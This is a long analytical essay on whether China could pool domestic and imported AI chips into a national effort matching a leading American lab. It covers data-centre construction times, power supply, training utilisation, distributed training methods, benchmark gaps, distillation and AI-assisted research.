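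The second Memphis cluster is about four times as large as the first, which has since grown to 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment after less than eight months and 946 megawatts after fifteen and a half. This was slower than planned. About six months into the work, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relayed a report that xAI had secured the power to deploy more than a gigawatt that quarter. Builders at the sites Epoch AI tracks have needed, or expect to need, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, including power for cooling and other equipment.

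The VNET campus in Inner Mongolia reached 221 megawatts 20 months after its builders cleared the land in March 2024, compared with under eight months for a similar amount in Memphis. The first VNET building opened after 15 months, and Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 700 megawatts by autumn 2027. The campus may have been even slower than these figures suggest, because Epoch assumes that each VNET building opened three months after its structure was complete, while its default for American sites is five months after the roof. Satellite images cannot show whether construction or chip deliveries limited the pace.

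The campus is in Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres from Beijing that has become China's busiest building site for AI. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) gives the local authorities' figures: 109 signed projects worth over 700 billion yuan, and 720,000 server racks, 460,000 of them in operation. The city's computing capacity is 190,000 petaflops. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, it equals the capacity of about 190,000 H100s, or a sixth of Colossus 2.

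Chinese companies are planning and building much larger sites. DeepSeek wants to add a gigawatt in Ulanqab, split between its own buildings and rented ones, with some of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Zhipu (Z.ai) is also building a gigawatt site and plans to use only Chinese chips. The energy company Envision opened a campus in August with a planned capacity of two gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The article's claim that the campus is already the world's largest is based on its planned capacity.

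Chinese companies are already planning more data center space than they can fill with domestic chips. At the VNET campus's rate of about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's sites would together hold 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than China's factories are likely to produce in 2027.

### Why larger projects take longer

Larger clusters take longer to build because they require new kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, the period between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent $30 million of GPUs almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A $3 billion cluster needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $10 billion to $30 billion the developer may also need a power plant, which takes two to three years. A $300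 billion investment would require new chip factories and take four to five years.

Investors lengthen the delay because they want to see what one cluster earns before paying for one ten times as large. Epoch AI extrapolates that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

The two Memphis clusters fit the estimate well. Colossus 2 reached eleven times the first cluster's initial size and took about eleven months longer. But two projects by one company are weak evidence, and Epoch AI says the true effect may be only four months per tenfold increase.

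A government could avoid part of the delay by committing the money in advance instead of waiting for profits. But China can't order more chips from TSMC, so it would have to expand chip factories, the slowest step, for a much smaller build-up than an American company would. Epoch AI estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment. That equipment comes chiefly from the Dutch company ASML, whose most advanced machines China cannot buy. Berg and Ho mention that developers also need time for smaller trial runs before they risk a very large one, and money does not remove that delay.

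The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, if a country planned a site to match today's record and took 20 months to build it, the site would open with about a seventh of the compute of the new record holder. The trend may slow, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists no site above 2.3 gigawatts before the end of 2028, a little over twice the power of the largest today. But newer chips will get more computing out of each gigawatt.

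### Power and permits

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, which a single American site could get from gas plants already due in 2027. That figure is probably far too low. It implies 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs 0.85. Part of the difference seems to arise because they scale power use down in line with 40% utilisation, but a chip at that utilisation draws much more than 40% of its maximum power. At Colossus 2's rate, the project would need 23 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that all American AI data centres together will use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, so a merged American project would have to leave most chips where they are.

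American companies get power quickly by generating it themselves while they wait for the grid. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will initially rely on its own gas plant, and xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Local politics can still stop a project. Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres and that residents oppose a Stargate site in Michigan. A president could use the Defense Production Act to move a national project's generators to the front of the queue, but it is less clear whether the Act could override a town's ban.

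China has more spare electricity, mostly far from its big cities. Wind and solar made up nearly 48% of its generating capacity by March 2026, according to Global Neighbours, and the windy north often produces more than it can use. Ma points out that the new five-year energy plan treats computing as a use for this surplus, with direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centres. The area around Ulanqab's main industrial zone has room for another 10 gigawatts of wind and solar, which could generate 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). That averages 3.4 gigawatts, enough for three very large campuses, although they would need storage or grid power when the wind drops.

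Permits and grid connections can delay Chinese projects too. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that large projects need national approval before construction, that new data centres in the region it covers must get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, and that in some parts of China connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than building it. Beijing could waive the rules for a project it wanted, but it would still have to build the power lines.

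China's advantage in electricity has not yet given it larger AI sites. Ulanqab's data centres used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global (2026), and officials expect 9 billion for the whole year. That would average about one gigawatt for the entire city, roughly what Colossus 2's computing equipment alone can draw. Cheap power also saves little money. At Ulanqab's rate of about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt costs about $460 million a year, just over 1% of the $38 billion cost of building a gigawatt of AI equipment, so China can afford to run chips that use twice as much electricity if it can get them.

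### A schedule for a Chinese effort

Suppose Beijing decides in January 2027 to concentrate computing power in one effort in Ulanqab. From the fourth month, the effort receives 80% of new domestic chips, the share used in *AI 2027*. If domestic output is 0.7 million H100-equivalents a year, the middle of the range for 2027, the effort receives about 47,000 a month. Each requires 1.8 kilowatts, so every month's delivery adds 84 megawatts to the power the site needs.

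VNET's campus added an average of 11 megawatts a month over its first 20 months, and a new site built at that pace could not keep up with chip deliveries. Even at the Memphis pace, the first halls would open in the eighth month, and construction would stay slightly behind deliveries for at least the next year. To save time, Beijing would have to take over halls that other companies have already built or begun. Those companies would have trouble filling them anyway, because their chips would be going to the state.

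The table starts with half of Ulanqab's idle racks, assuming builders can refit them for AI in six months. These would provide about 0.3 gigawatts if they draw as much power as the racks in use. The table then includes the rest of VNET's campus, DeepSeek's site in stages and the first halls of a new campus.

| Months | Work going on in parallel | Chips delivered by the end (H100-equivalents) | Power they need (GW) | Power ready (GW) |
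|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose sites, issue permits, redirect chip orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3 | Refit idle halls, clear land for a new campus, order grid and chip-making equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–6 | Open refitted halls, build substations, start new halls | 140,000 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 7–9 | Open the rest of VNET's campus, extend power lines | 280,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10–12 | Open the first part of DeepSeek's site | 420,000 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
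| 13–15 | Open the first halls of the new campus | 560,000 | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| 16–18 | Open more of DeepSeek's site | 700,000 | 1.25 | 1.7 |

Construction limits the build-up for about the first six months, and chip deliveries limit it after that. More construction money would then only add empty halls. Money for chip factories would help eventually, but an upgrade begun in the second month would add nothing within the 18 months shown. By mid-2028 the effort would have 700,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 alone should have 1.8 million by early 2027. If Chinese memory production grows as fast in 2028 as Epoch AI expects, deliveries would speed up and the effort could pass a million before the end of that year.

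If the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong were suddenly released, many would sit in warehouses until data halls were ready for them. Running them all at once would take more than 0.8 gigawatts, at the first Memphis cluster's rate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

In *AI 2027*, power also arrives before the chips. The development zone has enough power for the world's largest cluster in mid-2026, more than a year before the national effort reaches its full size in late 2027. That order is plausible, but the chips arrive implausibly fast. To hold 2 million H100-equivalents by February 2027, the zone would have to receive roughly 200,000 a month, more than four times the rate in the schedule above.

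## Can pooled and mixed chips train a frontier model?

On the schedule above, a Chinese national effort could have 700,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2028, but training would use only part of their rated speed. Slow links, breakdowns and mismatched hardware leave chips idle, and a fleet pooled from many owners would have more of these problems than one that a single lab designed for training.

### How chips share a training run

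A single H100 would take about 1,700 years to complete GPT-4's training run at 40% utilisation, and the model would not fit in its memory. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. The groups average their corrections to the parameters after every step so that the copies stay identical. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the calculations within one layer of the model and combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles different layers. Many recent models also contain "experts", blocks of parameters of which only a few process any given piece of text. In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, and each piece of text is sent to the chips holding the experts that will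 process it.

All of this leaves chips idle. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from China Telecom's AI lab, gives the example of a pipeline with four stages and eight batches of data. The last stage waits three turns for its first batch, and the first stage finishes three turns before the last. Each stage works for eight of the step's 11 turns, so the chips are idle 27% of the time.

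China Telecom removed this loss by giving up the pipeline. It spread each copy of its model over chips in the same SuperPoD, Huawei's name for a group of racks joined by very fast links. Each chip fetched a layer's parameters just before using them, and only the averaged corrections crossed the slower links between SuperPoDs. In a test on 1,024 chips, the time per step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. The method works only where many chips share fast links, and chips in scattered clusters don't share them.

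Mixing chips of different speeds also leaves some of them waiting. If 1,000 H200s and 1,000 Ascend 950s, which are half as fast, take equal portions of every step, the H200s wait half the time, and chips rated at 1,500 H100-equivalents do the work of 1,000. A developer could give the slower chips less to do, but the two chips also differ in memory and software, so engineers would have to write and test the same calculations twice. According to Chen, a Chinese government research institute considers incompatibility between chips a major obstacle to using the country's compute flexibly.

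Failures become more frequent as a run uses more chips, because one broken chip can stop all the others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the American developer Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. The run restarted 103 times in about 20 days of training, or once every 4.7 hours. It typically took ten minutes to resume and another 34 to get back to 90% of full speed. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every 17 minutes and would rarely reach full speed, so developers with clusters of that size must do much better. Reflection had already set aside eight of the 72 chips in each rack, partly as spares, and after further fixes the share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73% to 92%.

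### What lower utilisation costs

At 40% utilisation, the Chinese effort's 700,000 H100-equivalents would do as much work as 280,000 H100s at full utilisation. At 25%, they would do the work of 175,000, which would take only 437,500 H100-equivalents at 40%. The drop in utilisation is therefore equivalent to losing 262,500 H100-equivalents, or four and a half months of all the domestic chip output assumed in the schedule. It also lowers the ratio r of the pooled effort to the top lab. With half of China's compute and a sixfold national gap, r falls from 0.42 to 0.26 if the lab stays at 40%.

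A figure of 25% would not be unusually bad. Beam's pretraining reached 21% at its steady pace and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Useful steps took up only 77% of the run's total time, so Reflection got about 14% of its chips' rated performance overall. Beam was Reflection's first open model, and an experienced lab probably does better. Still, the 40% that Dean assumes looks optimistic for a Chinese national effort, which would be a new organisation working with less familiar chips.

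### Huawei's very large systems

Huawei's chips are individually weak, so the company links many of them to work as one large computer. Its newest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 processors in 160 cabinets. Asia Society reports that Huawei planned the full system for the last quarter of 2026. At half an H100 per processor, it equals about 4,100 H100s. The fast links in one of Reflection's Nvidia racks join the equivalent of only about 180. A developer using Huawei's system can therefore split a model over many more chips before slow links become a problem.

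Huawei's Atlas 950 system needs a lot of space, power and networking equipment. An Nvidia rack holds about seven times as much computing power as an average Atlas 950 cabinet. At the VNET campus's rate of power use, one full system would need about 7 megawatts, roughly twice as much as Colossus 2 needs for the same computing power. *IndexServe* (2026), a paper on running models on Huawei's previous generation of machines, describes 16 racks, four of which contain only communication equipment. An Asia Society contributor calls Huawei's approach expensive but viable for training, and less effective at reducing the cost of inference.

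Even the Atlas 950 is small compared with a frontier cluster. An effort with 700,000 H100-equivalents would need about 170 of these systems and would again depend on slower links between them. Shenzhen's cluster of roughly 14,000 Ascend 910C chips gives some evidence about how well Huawei's systems combine. Its first phase, about a fifth of the final size, achieved 93% "linearity" on a Huawei model, according to DIGITIMES's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* (2026). Linearity compares a cluster's speed with the speed expected if a smaller group of the same chips scaled perfectly. It does not measure utilisation, so a cluster with 93% linearity could still waste three-quarters of its rated performance. The figure also comes from the project's own materials.

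### Models trained on Chinese chips

A model can run well on chips that are poor at training it. In June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference (running models) but struggling with training. Training has two main stages. Pretraining, which usually takes the most compute, teaches the model from huge amounts of text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. In mid-June, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, knew of no top Chinese model pretrained on domestic chips.

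Two weeks later the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It was the largest model trained entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). The training cluster had about 50,000 processors. Meituan reports in the model's documentation, *LongCat-2.0*, that it never had to return to an earlier version during pretraining.

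The run was not especially large. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about half of GPT-4's 2022 training run. Meituan also says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". Two million would mean 40 days on 50,000 chips. Outsiders infer from technical clues that the chips were Ascend 910Cs, but Meituan has not confirmed this, according to xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. If they were 910Cs, utilisation was about 7%, or 15% if Meituan counts each of a 910C's two dies as an accelerator. The higher figure is similar to what Reflection got from Nvidia's chips.

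In early December China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters (17 billion active) that it trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. These may also be single dies, because *IndexServe* describes "910C" processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each, the amount xyzlabs gives for one die. The cluster was thus equivalent to between 3,300 and 6,600 H100s, less than 1% of Colossus 2. China Telecom is now training models with about a trillion parameters on Ascend chips.

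Its engineers found that the 910C is fast at multiplying matrices but weaker at other calculations and at reading memory, so they gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. This made training about 10% faster. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei shaped an earlier model around similar weaknesses. Some problems mattered mainly at scale. The AI chips had to wait when the ordinary processors that assign them work were busy with other tasks. Fixing this increased training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips but by 5–10% on 8,192, so a national cluster might have problems that no Chinese developer has yet had to solve.

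Other companies have moved part of their training to domestic chips. ByteDance has pretrained its open Seed-OSS models on them (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*), and Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend. James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Zhipu also used 100,000 domestic chips for GLM-5.3-Flash, but they ran the finished model rather than training it. Inference at that scale is much easier than training because small groups of chips can each serve different users, and a failure in one group does not stop the rest.

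The Asia Society's contributors found that most of China's frontier training still relied on Nvidia chips abroad. The November rule on remote access has given developers more reason to reduce that reliance. But these cases show only that Chinese chips can train large models. None of the published accounts describes a run that combined chips from different makers or approached the size a national effort would attempt.

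### Training across distant sites

A state would find pooling much easier if it could leave chips where they are. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that developers normally train a large model in one data centre because every training step requires an exchange of data among all the chips. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes these exchanges less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100, and then sends the total change in its parameters to a central program, which averages the changes from all sites and returns an updated model.

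Sites need much less bandwidth if they exchange smaller corrections less often. Suppose two sites train a model of LongCat-2.0's size in 30-second steps. If they exchange a 16-bit correction for every parameter after each step, they need a link of about 850 gigabits per second. If they exchange 4-bit corrections every 100 steps, they need about 2 gigabits per second. Even at the high price of private lines in China, the slower link would cost almost nothing compared with the chips.

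The original method still made fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by researchers at Google, describes a version that lets each site continue at its own speed. The central program waits only for a minimum number of sites and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year, a conventional run that can continue with fewer chips does useful work 40% of the time, compared with 80% when the chips are split into eight independent groups.

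The real experiments were much smaller. Google used on the order of a thousand physical chips and only simulated the failures of a larger fleet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training at one site. LongCat-2.0 has 130 times as many parameters, though only four times as many are active at once. Rare exchanges may also reduce quality, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's main limitation. Reddy's simulations suggest that training tolerates rough corrections and a few missed exchanges, but they used tiny models. Even a very low error rate in the few bits that set the scale of the corrections ruined a run.

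DiLoCo also requires a full copy of the model at every site. In China Telecom's test, each copy of its 285-billion-parameter model occupied 256 chips. If chip count scales in proportion to parameters, a model like LongCat-2.0 would need about 1,400 chips per copy. This rules out the batches of a few hundred chips that smugglers have sold, but not sites such as Horinger or the larger campuses in Ulanqab. A state would do best to join several big sites, each with only one kind of chip, so that Nvidia and Huawei chips don't have to synchronize at every training step. This seems technically plausible, but no published run has done it at the frontier.

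### Work that scattered chips can do

Much of a lab's work doesn't need one huge cluster. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of post-training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. The attempts are independent, so different clusters can generate them. Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generate attempts for every chip that adjusted Beam's parameters, so about four-fifths of its 10,500 chips did work that is easier to split across clusters.

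Reflection did not show that those chips could be far apart. The only things it spread across more than 20 clusters in four regions were the simulated computers on which Beam practised. Distant chips would also receive each new version of the model later, and attempts by an outdated version are less useful for training. China Telecom handles such delays by letting long tasks continue under a newer version and, if necessary, discarding old attempts. Letting generation and training proceed separately can also save time. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that this approach made Meituan's reinforcement learning more than three times as fast on tens of thousands of chips.

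| Work | What the chips must exchange | Suitable for scattered chips? |
|---|---|---|
| One conventional pretraining run | Corrections after every step | No |
| Pretraining with DiLoCo | Corrections every hundred steps or so | Only at large sites |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | New versions of the model and finished attempts | Yes, with some delay |
| Writing or filtering training data | Finished text | Yes |
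| Small experiments | Results at the end | Yes, if each fits in one cluster |
| Serving users | Almost nothing between groups of chips | Yes |

This makes pooling more useful than the problems of a single giant run suggest, because experiments take most of a lab's research compute. A state could reserve its best uniform cluster for pretraining and give other sites the remaining work without moving their chips. The Asia Society expects Moonshot and Alibaba to adopt Huawei's chips in a similar order, using them for inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before their main pretraining runs. Huawei's 950PR is only partly suited even to this work because it has slower memory, and generating attempts for reinforcement learning is largely writing text, which requires a chip to reread its memory for every token.

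## Would matching a top lab's compute match its models?

If the engineering works and a Chinese national effort gets as much useful compute as a top American lab, its models would probably gain several months of progress but might still be behind. Chinese developers already do well with little compute, but they also lack knowledge of methods that American labs found by running experiments.

### How far behind Chinese models are

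The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag seems to have grown during 2025. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January with a score of 139, which beat OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old. In December DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145, below OpenAI's o3 from April and nine points below the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a nine-point gap is about eight months of progress.

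For 2026, Epoch AI compares models by openness instead of country. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI reports that since January they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points. At 14 points a year, however, eight points is about seven months of progress, not four. Its earlier estimate of three months and seven points has the same mismatch, probably because American labs improve in jumps. An open model can match the old record quickly and still be far below the new one.

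US government evaluators found a wider gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It also found that the gap was widening. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, shows a roughly constant gap. CAISI's eight-month figure is still plausible, since it equals the lag on Epoch AI's index in December 2025.

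Chinese models then narrowed the gap over the summer. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models scored 6% below American ones on leading tests in June, compared with 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published.

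By November, American models again held the top three places in Artificial Analysis's ranking, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Ahmed forecasts that the lag may grow to as much as nine months, which would be slightly more than the gap of late 2025 and well short of the 14-month maximum.

All these measurements leave out models that labs use internally before releasing them. If an American lab works with a new model for three months before outsiders can try it, the real gap is three months longer than the public one, minus any similar delay in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace has barely changed apart from one jump, but that including its internal models makes the acceleration clear.

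### What a compute gap is worth in months

A developer with several times less compute may lag by only a few months, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI separates this effect from growth in compute by comparing models' scores with the FLOP used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that compute efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

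Suppose the leader has g times the follower's compute, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of h each year. If the better methods reach both sides, the follower can repeat the leader's result after t years, where

t = ln g / ln(6h).

The table gives the lag in months, first with no growth in the follower's compute and then with the 2.25-fold annual growth that Dean forecast for China.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag with no growth | Lag with 2.25-fold growth |
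|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 11.5 |

Parrack's estimate of a 3.5-fold compute gap between leading labs gives a lag of about six months, and the sixfold national gap gives about eight. The measured lags are in the same range, so a large compute gap is compatible with a short lag. By the same formula, if the state pooled compute to give one developer 2.5 times as much, that developer would see a one-time reduction in its lag of about four months.

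This is a crude model. It ignores differences in skill and assumes that both sides split their compute between training and other work in the same way. It also treats every FLOP as equally useful, which Epoch AI's data on individual AI models contradict.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
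| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-4 by 19 points with a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored two points higher. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if that figure is five times too high, Grok 4 still used more than 20 times as much compute as Kimi. A state that gave a giant cluster to a mediocre developer might therefore spend a lot of money and still get a mediocre model.

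Data that Anthropic released in December support this. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and larger pretraining runs usually lower it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Better reinforcement learning improved these models more than better pretraining did. Reinforcement learning also needs compute, but, as noted above, scattered chips can do much of that computation.

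### Learning from the leader

A leading lab's finished model shows rivals that its approach works, even if the lab never publishes the method. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1-mini, but DeepSeek passed o1-mini's score four months later. DeepSeek already knew that long reasoning was worth training for, so it could skip testing many other ideas first.

Distillation gives a follower more direct help. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any reasoning the model displays, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This saves much of the work of writing good examples and learning by trial and error which behaviour to reward. Unlike stealing the model, distillation does not give the developer its parameters.

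On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

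How much distillation contributes is harder to establish. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, and a model's scores do not show what caused its gains. Alibaba raised its Qwen3-235B model from 139 to 145 points between April and July 2025, and Epoch AI gives the same estimate of training compute for both versions. The gain could have come from Alibaba's own improvements to post-training or from training on a large set of a stronger model's answers.

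The crackdown on distillation may test whether distillation is the main reason the lag isn't longer. If it is, an effective block should push the lag well above the six to eight months that the compute gap alone would predict. Ahmed's figure of nine months would only just exceed that range, and he attributes the pressure on Chinese labs partly to chips.

Distillation also becomes less useful as a follower catches up. It transfers abilities that the stronger model already has, so it is a poor way to learn things that no model can yet do.

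### Small training runs and huge research budgets

On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Together, these findings seem to undermine the whole case for a build-up. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he knows the true compute figures, which outsiders had typically overestimated.

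A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is well within China's reach. Huawei's Horinger data centre could complete one in 36 days at 40% utilisation, without any pooling. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the disclosed figure includes post-training and worries that it makes monitoring large clusters a less effective way to control dangerous AI. Vladimir Nesov replies that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and guesses that its next one will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 700,000 H100-equivalents in the schedule above could complete even that run in about two months at 40% utilisation, or just over three at 25%.

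Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because the final training run uses only a small part of a lab's compute. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to You. That quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but a lab also needs compute to find a method before the final run, and most ideas fail.

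Many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. A lab with only enough compute for the smaller run might reasonably drop the technique. So some of the "algorithmic progress" that Kaplan describes probably depended on Anthropic having enough chips to notice it.

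Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the relationship:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If two labs have the same amount of labour, counting work by both people and AI, the one with 3.5 times the research compute progresses about 1.8 times as fast. With six times the compute, it progresses 2.2 times as fast. The exponents behind these figures are guesses, but the first result is close to Parrack's estimate of 1.9 times.

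Anthropic may also get more out of its compute than others do. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks it does, though he cannot see competitors' data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a Chinese lab that trained a model with its own methods and as much compute as a Claude model would get a weaker one.

### Does AI-assisted research widen the lead?

The deadline argument depends on AI speeding up the research of whoever has the best models and the most chips. The strongest evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work.

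METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good part of the conclusion on trust.

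Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of it. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong reason to buy more compute for the experiments they can now run. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's direct share below half. This makes the finding more worrying for a country short of chips, because better research tools would not give it the same speedup unless its research compute grew too.

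An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, reached a lower estimate for similar reasons. It suggested that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is only part of the research and researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its AI development, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good result to more compute and organisational investment. The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called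 recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The lab may have changed quickly in those two months, or its leaders may use the term loosely.

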